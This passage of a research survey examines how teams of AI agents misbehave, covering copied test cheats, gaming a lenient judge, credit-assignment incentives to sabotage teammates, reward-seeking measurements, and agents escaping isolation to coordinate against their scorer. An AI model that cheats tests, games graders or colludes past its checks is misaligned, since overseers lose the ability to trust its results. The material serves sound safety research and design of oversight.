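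Another option is to drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Suppose honest reviewers would give a patch 3, 5, 5 and 6, and an ally changes one of the 5s to a 10. The plain average rises from 4.75 to 6, while the trimmed average rises only from 5 to 5.5. But if allies change both 5s to 10s, the trimmed average rises by 3 points, to 8, while the plain average rises by 2.5. Li and colleagues found that trimming removed only 31 percent of a ring's advantage in pools of 50, and it could increase that advantage in small groups where allies often review the same patch.

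A more ambitious remedy is a selection rule under which no agent's ratings can affect its own chance of winning. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies agents that endorse one another and care only about being selected. It proves that any such rule that doesn't use chance will sometimes fail completely. Suppose A and B endorse each other, nobody else has an endorsement, and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its endorsement, B's result can't change, so the rule still can't pick B, even though B is now the only agent with an endorsement.

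Randomness makes a useful rule possible. The orchestrator divides the agents at random into two groups, tosses a coin to choose one group, and picks the agent in that group with the most endorsements from the other group. On average, the winner has at least a quarter as many endorsements as the most endorsed agent. No rule of this kind can guarantee more than half.

This rule removes the motive to underrate rivals, but it doesn't stop allies from endorsing each other. Alon and colleagues show that preventing even pairs of agents from gaining by colluding makes the endorsements almost useless for choosing a winner. With ten agents and one winner, a random choice guarantees, on average, a tenth of the endorsements that the most-endorsed agent has. A rule that prevents every pair from gaining can guarantee at most a ninth. The proof applies to rules that use only the agents' own endorsements,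 so an orchestrator that tests the patches or asks an outside judge can do better.

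## Bad team behaviour that needs no rivalry: copying and diffused responsibility

Suppose the orchestrator merges C's patch, which only reruns the logout test whenever it fails. The next day A and B get new bugs, and both submit patches that rerun the failing test. They may be trying to keep up with C, or they may have learned from the merge that the orchestrator accepts such patches. If they are acting only on what they learned, they would do the same even if the orchestrator merged every patch that passed. Or suppose A, B and C each repair one part of the logout page, and the page still fails because each assumed that someone else was testing the whole page. Neither case requires an agent to gain from another's loss, though an observer might suspect rivalry or a secret agreement in both.

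### Copying what the judge accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent passed the test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' previous submissions, each automatically labelled as accepted if it had passed the visible tests and as rejected if it hadn't.

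Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Only the teams had read that any submission that passed the visible tests would count as accepted, and Vaid attributes the gap to that sentence. Of 68 single agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not read it. These two groups also differ in team membership, but single agents without the sentence rarely cheated either, so the sentence is the likely cause.

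Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. No agent's reward depended on beating another. Cheating in these conditions is therefore very weak evidence of competition. Even if rivalry made every agent cheat, seeing an agent cheat would multiply the odds that it was competing by only 1/0.94, or about 1.06.

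The gap between 94 and 4 percent probably overstates the effect of copying, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment avoided this confound by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
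| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a similar result from an informal check, in which Claude Code ran 200 times on a code repository containing a planted, approved cheat and never copied it. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code. GPT-5.5 almost never did so on its first attempt, but copied more often after its own code had failed. A model's resistance in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

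Cheating can also spread without any sign of acceptance. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. But this happened on only one programming problem. On a second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

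### Permission and method

Other agents could infer from an accepted cheat that cheating is allowed, or they could learn from it how to cheat. Four of Vaid's results for GPT-5.6-luna help to separate these two effects.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Agents told what is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

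Permission to cheat and a visible method both seem to increase cheating. Information about acceptance raised it by more than 30 percentage points whether or not agents could see a cheat, and seeing a cheat raised it by more than 50 points with or without that information. The comparison is rough because the figures come from three experiments and the agents in the lower left cell worked alone.

The label probably mattered because it suggested that the cheat was permitted, since agents could find out whether it worked by running the visible tests themselves. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. When Vaid added a line telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, though some agents may have been avoiding a penalty rather than responding to the loss of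 permission.

Agents copied cheats nobody had approved, which suggests that they learn a method from a cheat rather than take it as permission. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. That rate is lower than for agents that saw unlabeled cheats, but far higher than for agents that saw no cheat. Showing single agents a working cheat without naming its author also raised cheating, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate had no further effect, which is some evidence against the permission explanation.

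Some copying may need neither a method nor permission from teammates. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. The failures showed them that honest work would be rejected.

The effect of permission is easier to isolate when agents don't need to learn how to break the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models recommended a supplier under a regulation that favored certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Any model can recommend the cheaper supplier without being shown how. When the penalty for breaking the rule was small and unlikely, news that a peer had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models. Peers' outcomes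 can therefore change whether an agent follows a rule, but there is stronger evidence that a peer's punishment deters violations than that a peer's escape encourages them. A peer that escapes an audit also hasn't had its behavior approved.

Vaid also tested whether the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. The code from the first problem would be useless on the second, so the carryover looks more like a lasting sense that cheating is allowed than like copying, although agents could still have reused the general trick of matching the expected answer.

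Copying can matter outside laboratory tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

### Stopping the spread

Warnings work best before the judge has accepted a cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments with unlabeled cheats, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84 agents. In another, 20 percent of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, but 82 percent did when the record marked it as accepted. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record itself, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

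Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the logout bug, the orchestrator could run the page a few hundred times with automatic reruns turned off before merging anything, which would expose C's patch. The orchestrator could also delete rejected cheats from the shared record, but nobody has tested whether this stops agents from copying them.

An orchestrator can make the problem worse by relying on past results. Hu and colleagues found that several orchestrators gave more tasks to an agent trained to cheat than to an otherwise identical honest one, because cheating improved its record of passed tests. Giving the cheating agent more tasks also exposes more of the team to its code. A separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions.

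### Work that belongs to nobody

No agent in Mawer's 200 runs copied the planted cheat, but none removed it either. An agent that leaves a fault alone may not want to exploit it, and may just think that fixing it is outside its job. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Members of a group are less likely to deal with a problem because each can leave it to someone else.

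*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing single agents with teams of the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

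No program could both catch 95 percent of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. A program that caught 95 percent of the cases would have to treat at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The budget covered treatment for at most 14, so staying within it would miss at least half the cases.

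The teams had one manager and eight programmers, all working toward the same goals. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. When the agents were Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a lone agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

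Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. All three were less common in Mythos Preview teams than when one agent worked alone, even though a team has more chances to run the test. If a lone agent tests the program 80 percent of the time, nine agents acting independently would test it less often only if each agent's chance of doing so fell below about 16 percent.

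Across all five models, the average gap in sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points. It shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, finding and fixing, so these behaviors accounted for 84 percent of it. They may not have caused that much of the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviors and did not assign them. The model that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors accounted for only 16 percent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffused responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis teams but a much weaker one for the news teams.

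The attempts to close the gap support the same explanation. Neither telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system's safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team's, though it worked less consistently for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. A safety document written by the manager raised the rate by 15 points, apparently by making the programmers more cautious rather than getting them to test more. The two together raised it by 32 points and were the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

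Nobody ranked these programmers, and those that stayed within their own modules were following their instructions. An observer who saw one ignore a fault in another's module might still think it was withholding help to sabotage the other.

### One agent for each user

The sepsis teams had shared goals, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, and the users wanted more than a shared resource could provide. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. Nobody ranked the agents, so they competed for resources rather than for a judge's approval.

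In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

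GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, which looked hostile. Yet runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so some agents may have been making room for more important jobs.

Conflicting interests don't explain most of the loss in the smaller teams. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the coordinator, even though each agent still served its own user. In another test, four agents had to get their users' patches merged before a deadline. The coordinator merged about 92 percent of the achievable value, and the teams about 80 percent. The teams reached 97 percent when a leader and every agent were told the patches' order of importance and the leader dropped the lowest-ranked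 one. Opus 5 teams did about as well without a leader once they knew the order.

Unread messages caused other apparent conflicts. An agent that seems to ignore a rival's user may just not have read that user's request. In a set of group bookings and food orders, one user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun, the agents honored the request 46 percent of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 percent.

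Agents can also get in each other's way because they make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, the average was 6.0 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Different numbers helped the agents spread out, which suggests they had been crowding toward the same choice without trying to beat each other.

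### The test that isolates rivalry

To test whether rivalry adds to this behaviour, researchers would have to vary only whether an agent's reward depends on its rank. The agents would keep the same jobs, tools and workspace, and see the same record of earlier work. In one condition, each agent would receive a reward proportional to its own score. In the other, the agent with the highest score would win a prize.

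The two rewards should be equally strong. In the running example, with two or three agents, a reward of 1 per point is as strong as a contest prize of 10. If the rewards match, the contest model predicts equal cheating in both conditions and sabotage only in the contest, so any extra cheating in the contest would be a response to rank itself.

| Cause of the bad behavior | Effect of changing only the reward rule | What should reduce the behavior |
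|---|---|---|
| Copying | None | Taking accepted cheats out of the record |
| Diffused responsibility | None | Putting one agent in charge of the whole result |
| Rivalry | More sabotage, and perhaps more cheating, when rank decides | Rewarding each agent for its own score |

The researchers would need to write the record in advance. Otherwise, if ranking caused a few extra cases of cheating in the first round and agents could see them, others would copy them in the second, which would inflate the apparent effect of rivalry. In both conditions, "accepted" would also have to mean that the code passed the tests, not that it won.

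Showing GPT-5.6-luna agents a record with an accepted cheat would leave little room for an increase in cheating, because 96 percent of them already cheat after seeing one. A record with an unlabeled cheat would leave more room. The experiment would also need about 390 agents per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 45 to 55 percent. With 84 per condition, the number Vaid often used, the difference would have to be about 22 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

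No study appears to have done this. Vaid came closest, with a condition where the teammate's accepted cheat also had a higher score, but the agents' rewards did not depend on their rank. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents common goals, and Paliskara and colleagues gave theirs competing users but did not rank them. Sakib and colleagues ranked the agents in their tournament, but also showed them the standings and penalized them for posting in the same place. The one-winner debates added a threat of removal. Vaid plans to release the planted records and the code, so other researchers could run a first version by adding a sentence about the reward to an existing experiment.

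## What training against one reward model teaches a team

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents were already trained, and their prompts described what they stood to gain. Training changes the model itself, and can do so even if the agent has no information about the score. When developers train several agents together, they have to decide how to turn a score for the team's work into a reward for each agent, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

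### Three ways to reward a team

Let R be the judge's score for the team's result. The simplest rule is a shared reward, which gives every agent the whole score:

r_i = R

With separate grades, the judge scores each agent's part of the work, and agent i receives its own grade:

r_i = g_i

Marginal credit, which researchers also call a difference reward, subtracts R₋ᵢ, the score without agent i:

r_i = R − R₋ᵢ

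Suppose A and C each write a working patch for the logout bug, and B tests the patches. The result is worth 10. Without B's tests it would be worth 6, and without any patch it would be worth nothing. A shared reward gives each agent 10. Marginal credit gives B 4 and gives A and C nothing, because either patch alone would have done just as well.

Under marginal credit, the agents therefore get only 4 points in total for a result worth 10, and A and C get none although the team needed a patch from one of them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by crediting each agent with the amount it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, averaged over all six possible orders. A adds 6 in the two orders where it joins first, 10 when it joins after B but before C, and nothing in the three orders where C is already there. Its average is 22/6, or about 3.67. C gets the same and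 B gets about 2.67, so the credits add up to 10. However, the judge has to score every subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

Grading agents separately can lead a team away from its best result. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two agents that each choose between two actions. The team earns 10 if both choose the first action, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose each agent gets 5 when the team earns 10, but when the team earns 7, the agent that chose the second action gets 6 and the other gets 1. Either agent can then gain a point by switching to the second action, although the team loses three. The other agent won't switch too, because both would then get nothing, so the team settles on 7. If the agent that switched got 4 and the other got 3, neither would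 have a reason to switch.

COMA, an algorithm that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a variant of marginal credit. Instead of removing an agent, it replaces the agent's contribution with others the agent might have made, and leaves everyone else's contribution as it was:

r_i = R − (average score over agent i's possible contributions)

The result is worth 10 if B tests the patches and 6 if it skips the tests. If B tests half the time, the average is 8, so B gets +2 for testing and −2 for skipping.

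COMA's main benefit over a shared reward is less noise. If both patches are broken, the team scores 0 however carefully B tests. A shared reward counts this against B's careful testing, while COMA gives B a neutral 0. Over many attempts, the effect of such bad luck averages out. The amount COMA subtracts doesn't depend on what B did, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, as with the group average in GRPO. In theory, a shared reward and marginal credit therefore teach the agents the same thing, but marginal credit needs fewer attempts.

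### Gaining credit by spoiling a substitute

That argument fails if an agent can affect what the team would achieve without that agent. Suppose A breaks C's patch. The team still has A's patch and B's tests, so the result is still worth 10. But without A's patch the result would now be worth nothing, so A's marginal credit rises from 0 to 10.

| Rule | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | A's reward after breaking C's patch |
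|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Marginal credit | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 8 |

This follows from the formulas, but no experiment described here has observed trained agents doing it. The Shapley value reduces A's gain from breaking C's patch but doesn't remove it. A shared reward gives A no reason to break C's patch, and a reason to protect it if A's own might fail.

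The size of the problem depends on how the system works out what would have happened without A. If it deletes A's patch from the finished project, the damage to C's patch remains and A gets 10. If it reruns the whole task without A, C's patch works and A gets 0. Rerunning the task takes far more computing, so developers may well choose to delete the patch instead, which rewards A for sabotaging C.

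COMA has a similar weakness when agents take turns. If A talks C out of a good idea early in a conversation, C's later messages reflect A's advice. Replacing A's messages while leaving C's alone would then underestimate how well the team would have done without A's messages.

### A team trained against a weaker judge

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, compared the three rules on programming problems. Three agents, each based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, discussed a problem in a group chat and submitted a program. Their instructions described the chat as private, but a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, read the chat and the program and gave a grade from 0 to 1. This grade was the only reward. Park also ran the real tests but kept their results out of the training, so the gap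 between the grade and the pass rate shows how far the judge overrated the work.

The table shows averages over five training runs, measured on 50 problems that the agents had not seen in training.

| Rule | Share of programs that passed | Judge's average grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
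| Team, marginal credit (COMA) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Marginal credit nearly closed the gap. The remaining 0.03 could be chance, since the standard error was 0.05, but the difference from the other two teams probably isn't. The improvement in the programs themselves is less certain, because the pass rate was only 0.10 higher than with a shared reward, with a standard error of about 0.07.

Park concludes that separate grades widen the gap, but separate grades did no worse than a shared reward. The single agent's gap, 0.16 ± 0.08, is too uncertain to show that working in a team made the gaming worse. Park's claim that the effect grows with training is also weak, because the gap under separate grades was 0.21 larger than under marginal credit halfway through training and 0.22 larger at the end.

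The judge was lenient, giving failing programs an average grade of 0.61 and working ones 0.73. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 on 40.5 percent of the problems, and a working program less than 0.5 on only 1.3 percent. In one case it praised the team's "discussion and peer review" and gave 0.8 to a program that failed the tests. The judge also read the agents' chat, so they could raise their grade by appearing careful.

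It is less clear why marginal credit helped. An agent's marginal credit is a change in the judge's grade, so a contribution that only looks good can still earn it. The COMA team's pass rate on the training problems rose by 13 percentage points, nearly as much as the 15 points under a shared reward. This makes it less likely that the team learned less about pleasing the judge simply because it learned less overall.

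The way Park combined the rewards may matter more. Park describes multiplying each agent's reward by the team's advantage, which measures how far the attempt scored above or below the others in its group. If the program followed this description, an agent's separate grade could change the size of an update, but the team's score decided its direction. That would explain why separate grades and a shared reward gave almost identical results. This version of COMA would also behave oddly when an agent lowered the grade of an attempt that was already below average. The agent's reward and the team's advantage would both be negative, so their product would be positive and training would reinforce what the agent did. The theory of marginal credit therefore doesn't predict Park's result, and someone should repeat the experiment with the standard formula before developers rely on the result.

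Park also looked for signs of how the teams gamed the judge, with checks that covered free-riding and collusion but not sabotage. Replacing a trained agent with an untrained one hardly changed a team's grade, which Park takes as evidence against free-riding, though replacing an agent that contributed nothing would also leave the grade unchanged. In the test for collusion, a simple classifier that read only the conversations could tell attempts with a large gap from attempts with a small one 67 to 74 percent of the time. It did best on the single agent, which had nobody to collude with, so it was probably detecting a style of writing that impressed the judge.

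How the judge scores the work may matter as much as how the system divides the reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single agent to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. Even without teammates, the agent learned to game a judge that scored each investigation by itself, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were harder to game.

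### Rewards without a judge

Two other studies replaced the judge with fixed rules for calculating rewards. They show what language models learn about one another from separate and shared rewards, but not whether a team would flatter a reward model.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games in which a player can gain by acting selfishly at the other's expense. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with its name and familiar labels removed. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a player that betrays a cooperative partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. In another game, two players divide coins that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Neither knows who has the higher value until they talk. Ten coins are worth 100 points if they all go to the player with the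 higher value, but only 55 if both players demand everything and get half each.

When each player's reward was its own payoff, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all ended up playing greedily in every game, though they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, the trained agents truthfully told each other who valued the coins more, and then both asked for all of them. But when Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, which was not learning, the Qwen model was taking advantage of it after about 150 steps, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. The researchers ran this experiment only once because it was expensive.

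In the training where both players learned, a single set of parameters played both sides, so shared parameters don't guarantee cooperation. If training rewards each copy for its own payoff, the model can learn to exploit its other copies. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary GRPO because the attempts can't take anything from each other.

Piche and colleagues also tried a shared reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Agents trained this way got the best possible result with each other, but they kept cooperating with greedy partners, who took nearly everything. A third method, Advantage Alignment, weights the partner's gains by how well the agent has done so far in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this method learned to copy their partner's last move, including betrayals. In the coin game, they cooperated with cooperative partners and resisted greedy ones. When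 the researchers trained new agents against six Advantage Alignment agents, chosen because they had learned to cooperate well, the new agents learned to cooperate too.

Liu and colleagues studied shared rewards in tasks closer to ordinary work. Their method, MAGRPO, adapts GRPO to teams by training every agent on the team's score.

In one task, two small Qwen models wrote a short and a long summary of the same post without seeing each other's text. Training raised their score from 23 percent of the maximum to 94.5 percent. The score depended on the lengths of the two summaries, how many words they had in common, and how many transition words they used. Most of the gain came from getting the lengths right. The agents learned to coordinate, but the score didn't measure whether the summaries were accurate.

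The programming results are more informative because they include real tests. One agent wrote a helper function while the other wrote the main program, and the team earned a bonus if the main program used the helper.

| | Two untrained agents | Two agents after training | One larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems: test score | 42.5% | 61.6% | 64.8% |
| Standard problems: cooperation score | 22.7% | 83.4% | None |
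| Problems that divide well: test score | 40.1% | 71.2% | 63.4% |
| Problems that divide well: cooperation score | 24.0% | 83.7% | None |

On the standard problems, the trained pair earned most of the cooperation bonus but did slightly worse on the tests than one larger model. Liu and colleagues found that some of these problems were too simple to divide, which encouraged the main agent to simply wrap the helper function to get the bonus. On problems that divide well, the pair beat the larger model, even after the researchers had trained that model on the same task (66.7 percent). A shared reward can teach useful teamwork when the measure of teamwork fits the task. The study did not train a team with separate grades, so it doesn't show whether a shared reward works better than separate ones.

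### Whether training makes agents care about the judge

Training can spread a habit that the judge never rewarded. Suppose half of an agent's reports end with a confident statement, and the accompanying patch passes for 70 percent of those reports and 50 percent of the others. If training copied only the successful attempts, the share of confident reports would rise from 50 to 58 percent (0.35/0.60), even if the judge looked only at the patch. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that links the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a simple model trained with GRPO, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with good actions and less common when it was negatively correlated.

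Reward-seeking could spread in the same way. An agent that works out what its grader rewards will often score well, so training may reinforce the habit of thinking about the grader as well as the work. This is hard to detect because an agent that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what the developer intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far a model sides with its grader over its developers. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what its grader and its developers preferred. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the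 two copies then behaved differently, each siding with its grader.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
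|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 programming tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences on coding style tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities' preferences changed little. This suggests that the late version hadn't just absorbed the documents better. Training a model to cheat on tests also increased reward-seeking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

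Other models may not develop the habit. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempt by a pseudonymous researcher, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, also points out that reward-seeking may never emerge, however long training lasts. This makes sense if a model can already earn high scores without considering the grader, since doing so would bring no more reward.

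Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which features of training make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, training on more varied tasks should favor habits that are useful in all of them. Working out what the grader rewards is one such habit, so if the prediction holds, adding tasks to make an agent more versatile could also make it more attentive to its judge.

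None of these experiments involved a team or an orchestrator. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a kind of grader, but they stress that reward-seeking may depend on context, so it might not extend to an orchestrator's verdict. Researchers could use their method to test this directly. They could give one copy of a model documents stating that orchestrators prefer confident reports, give another copy documents stating that orchestrators prefer candid ones, and compare the two copies' reports on the same patch.

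### Agents that gave up their own scores

An incident at OpenAI seems to contradict the idea that agents seek their own reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and their main project was tricking the program that scored them.

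Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to risk its own task. Some agents volunteered to shut down the program they were supposed to hack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. Other agents set up a script to report to the group what the scorer did next, then submitted their answers, which ended their runs. *Sacrifice Rational* (Henry, 2026) recounts a case from METR's report in which an agent hesitated for two hours before agreeing to this. It reasoned that the result had "high value to many" and that an earlier error had already lowered the value of its own run.

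The last remark is important because many of the agents making these sacrifices had little to lose. They expected the scorer to disqualify any agent whose records showed that it had seen the answer improperly, so an agent that had already seen it thought it had almost no chance of a good score. Agents recruiting others looked for those with little of their budget left, and told one that it had nothing to lose while the experiment could help hundreds. The agents were often giving up their runs to get around a check of the records that the scorer didn't actually perform.

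Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. METR found that agents usually shared information with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Cooperative training is one possible explanation. Suppose an agent has probability p of completing its own task, and by giving up that chance it can raise the probability of success for each of n others by d. If the reward is the sum of everyone's scores, the sacrifice is worthwhile when:

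n·d > p

An agent with a 5 percent chance of succeeding at its own task should then give up that task if doing so raises 100 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points each, because the group gains 10 points and loses 5. Marginal credit would favor the same choice if the system measured the agent's effect on the group correctly, but grading each agent separately never would. If the agent's own task is impossible, its chance of success is zero, so any benefit to the others is enough.

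The agents in the July tests didn't share a score, so this explanation only works if a habit from training persists where it no longer brings any reward. Piche and colleagues showed that this can happen. The agents they trained on a shared reward kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. OpenAI has said that it trains agents to communicate on shared tasks and believes their search for hidden channels grew out of this training. That makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared a reward in training. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

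In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three other explanations as hypotheses. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable, imitated the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, or been influenced by cooperative training. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that five recent models often acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, and that two of them favored their own model family. They say it is unclear whether such concern played a part in the July incident. The agents may also have treated messages from the group's coordinators as instructions, much as a subagent follows an orchestrator. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that came directly or indirectly from a single coordinator.

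These explanations predict different behavior. If agents learned to maximize a group's total score, they should sacrifice more often when the stated benefit to others is larger. If they were obeying or giving in to pressure, the wording and number of requests should matter more than the benefit. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with separate grades and one with a shared reward, and then offer each the chance to give up its own score for strangers.

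Whatever made the agents cooperate, they cooperated against the scorer. A shared reward could encourage a team of subagents to do the same. It removes the motive to sabotage a teammate, but it also lets the whole team benefit from any trick that fools the judge. If C discovered that the judge gives full marks to patches that only rerun a failing test, A and B would have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting C would lower their own reward too.

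## When rivalry helps the judge

In a contest, A and B would have a reason to expose C's trick, because C's loss would improve their own chances. This is the best argument for letting subagents compete. It assumes that the rivals know things the judge doesn't, because they worked on the task themselves; that each gains when the judge learns of an error in another's work; and that exposing a real error is easier than inventing a convincing false one. If all three assumptions hold, the judge should learn more from the rivals together than from any one of them alone.

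### Two agents with checkable facts

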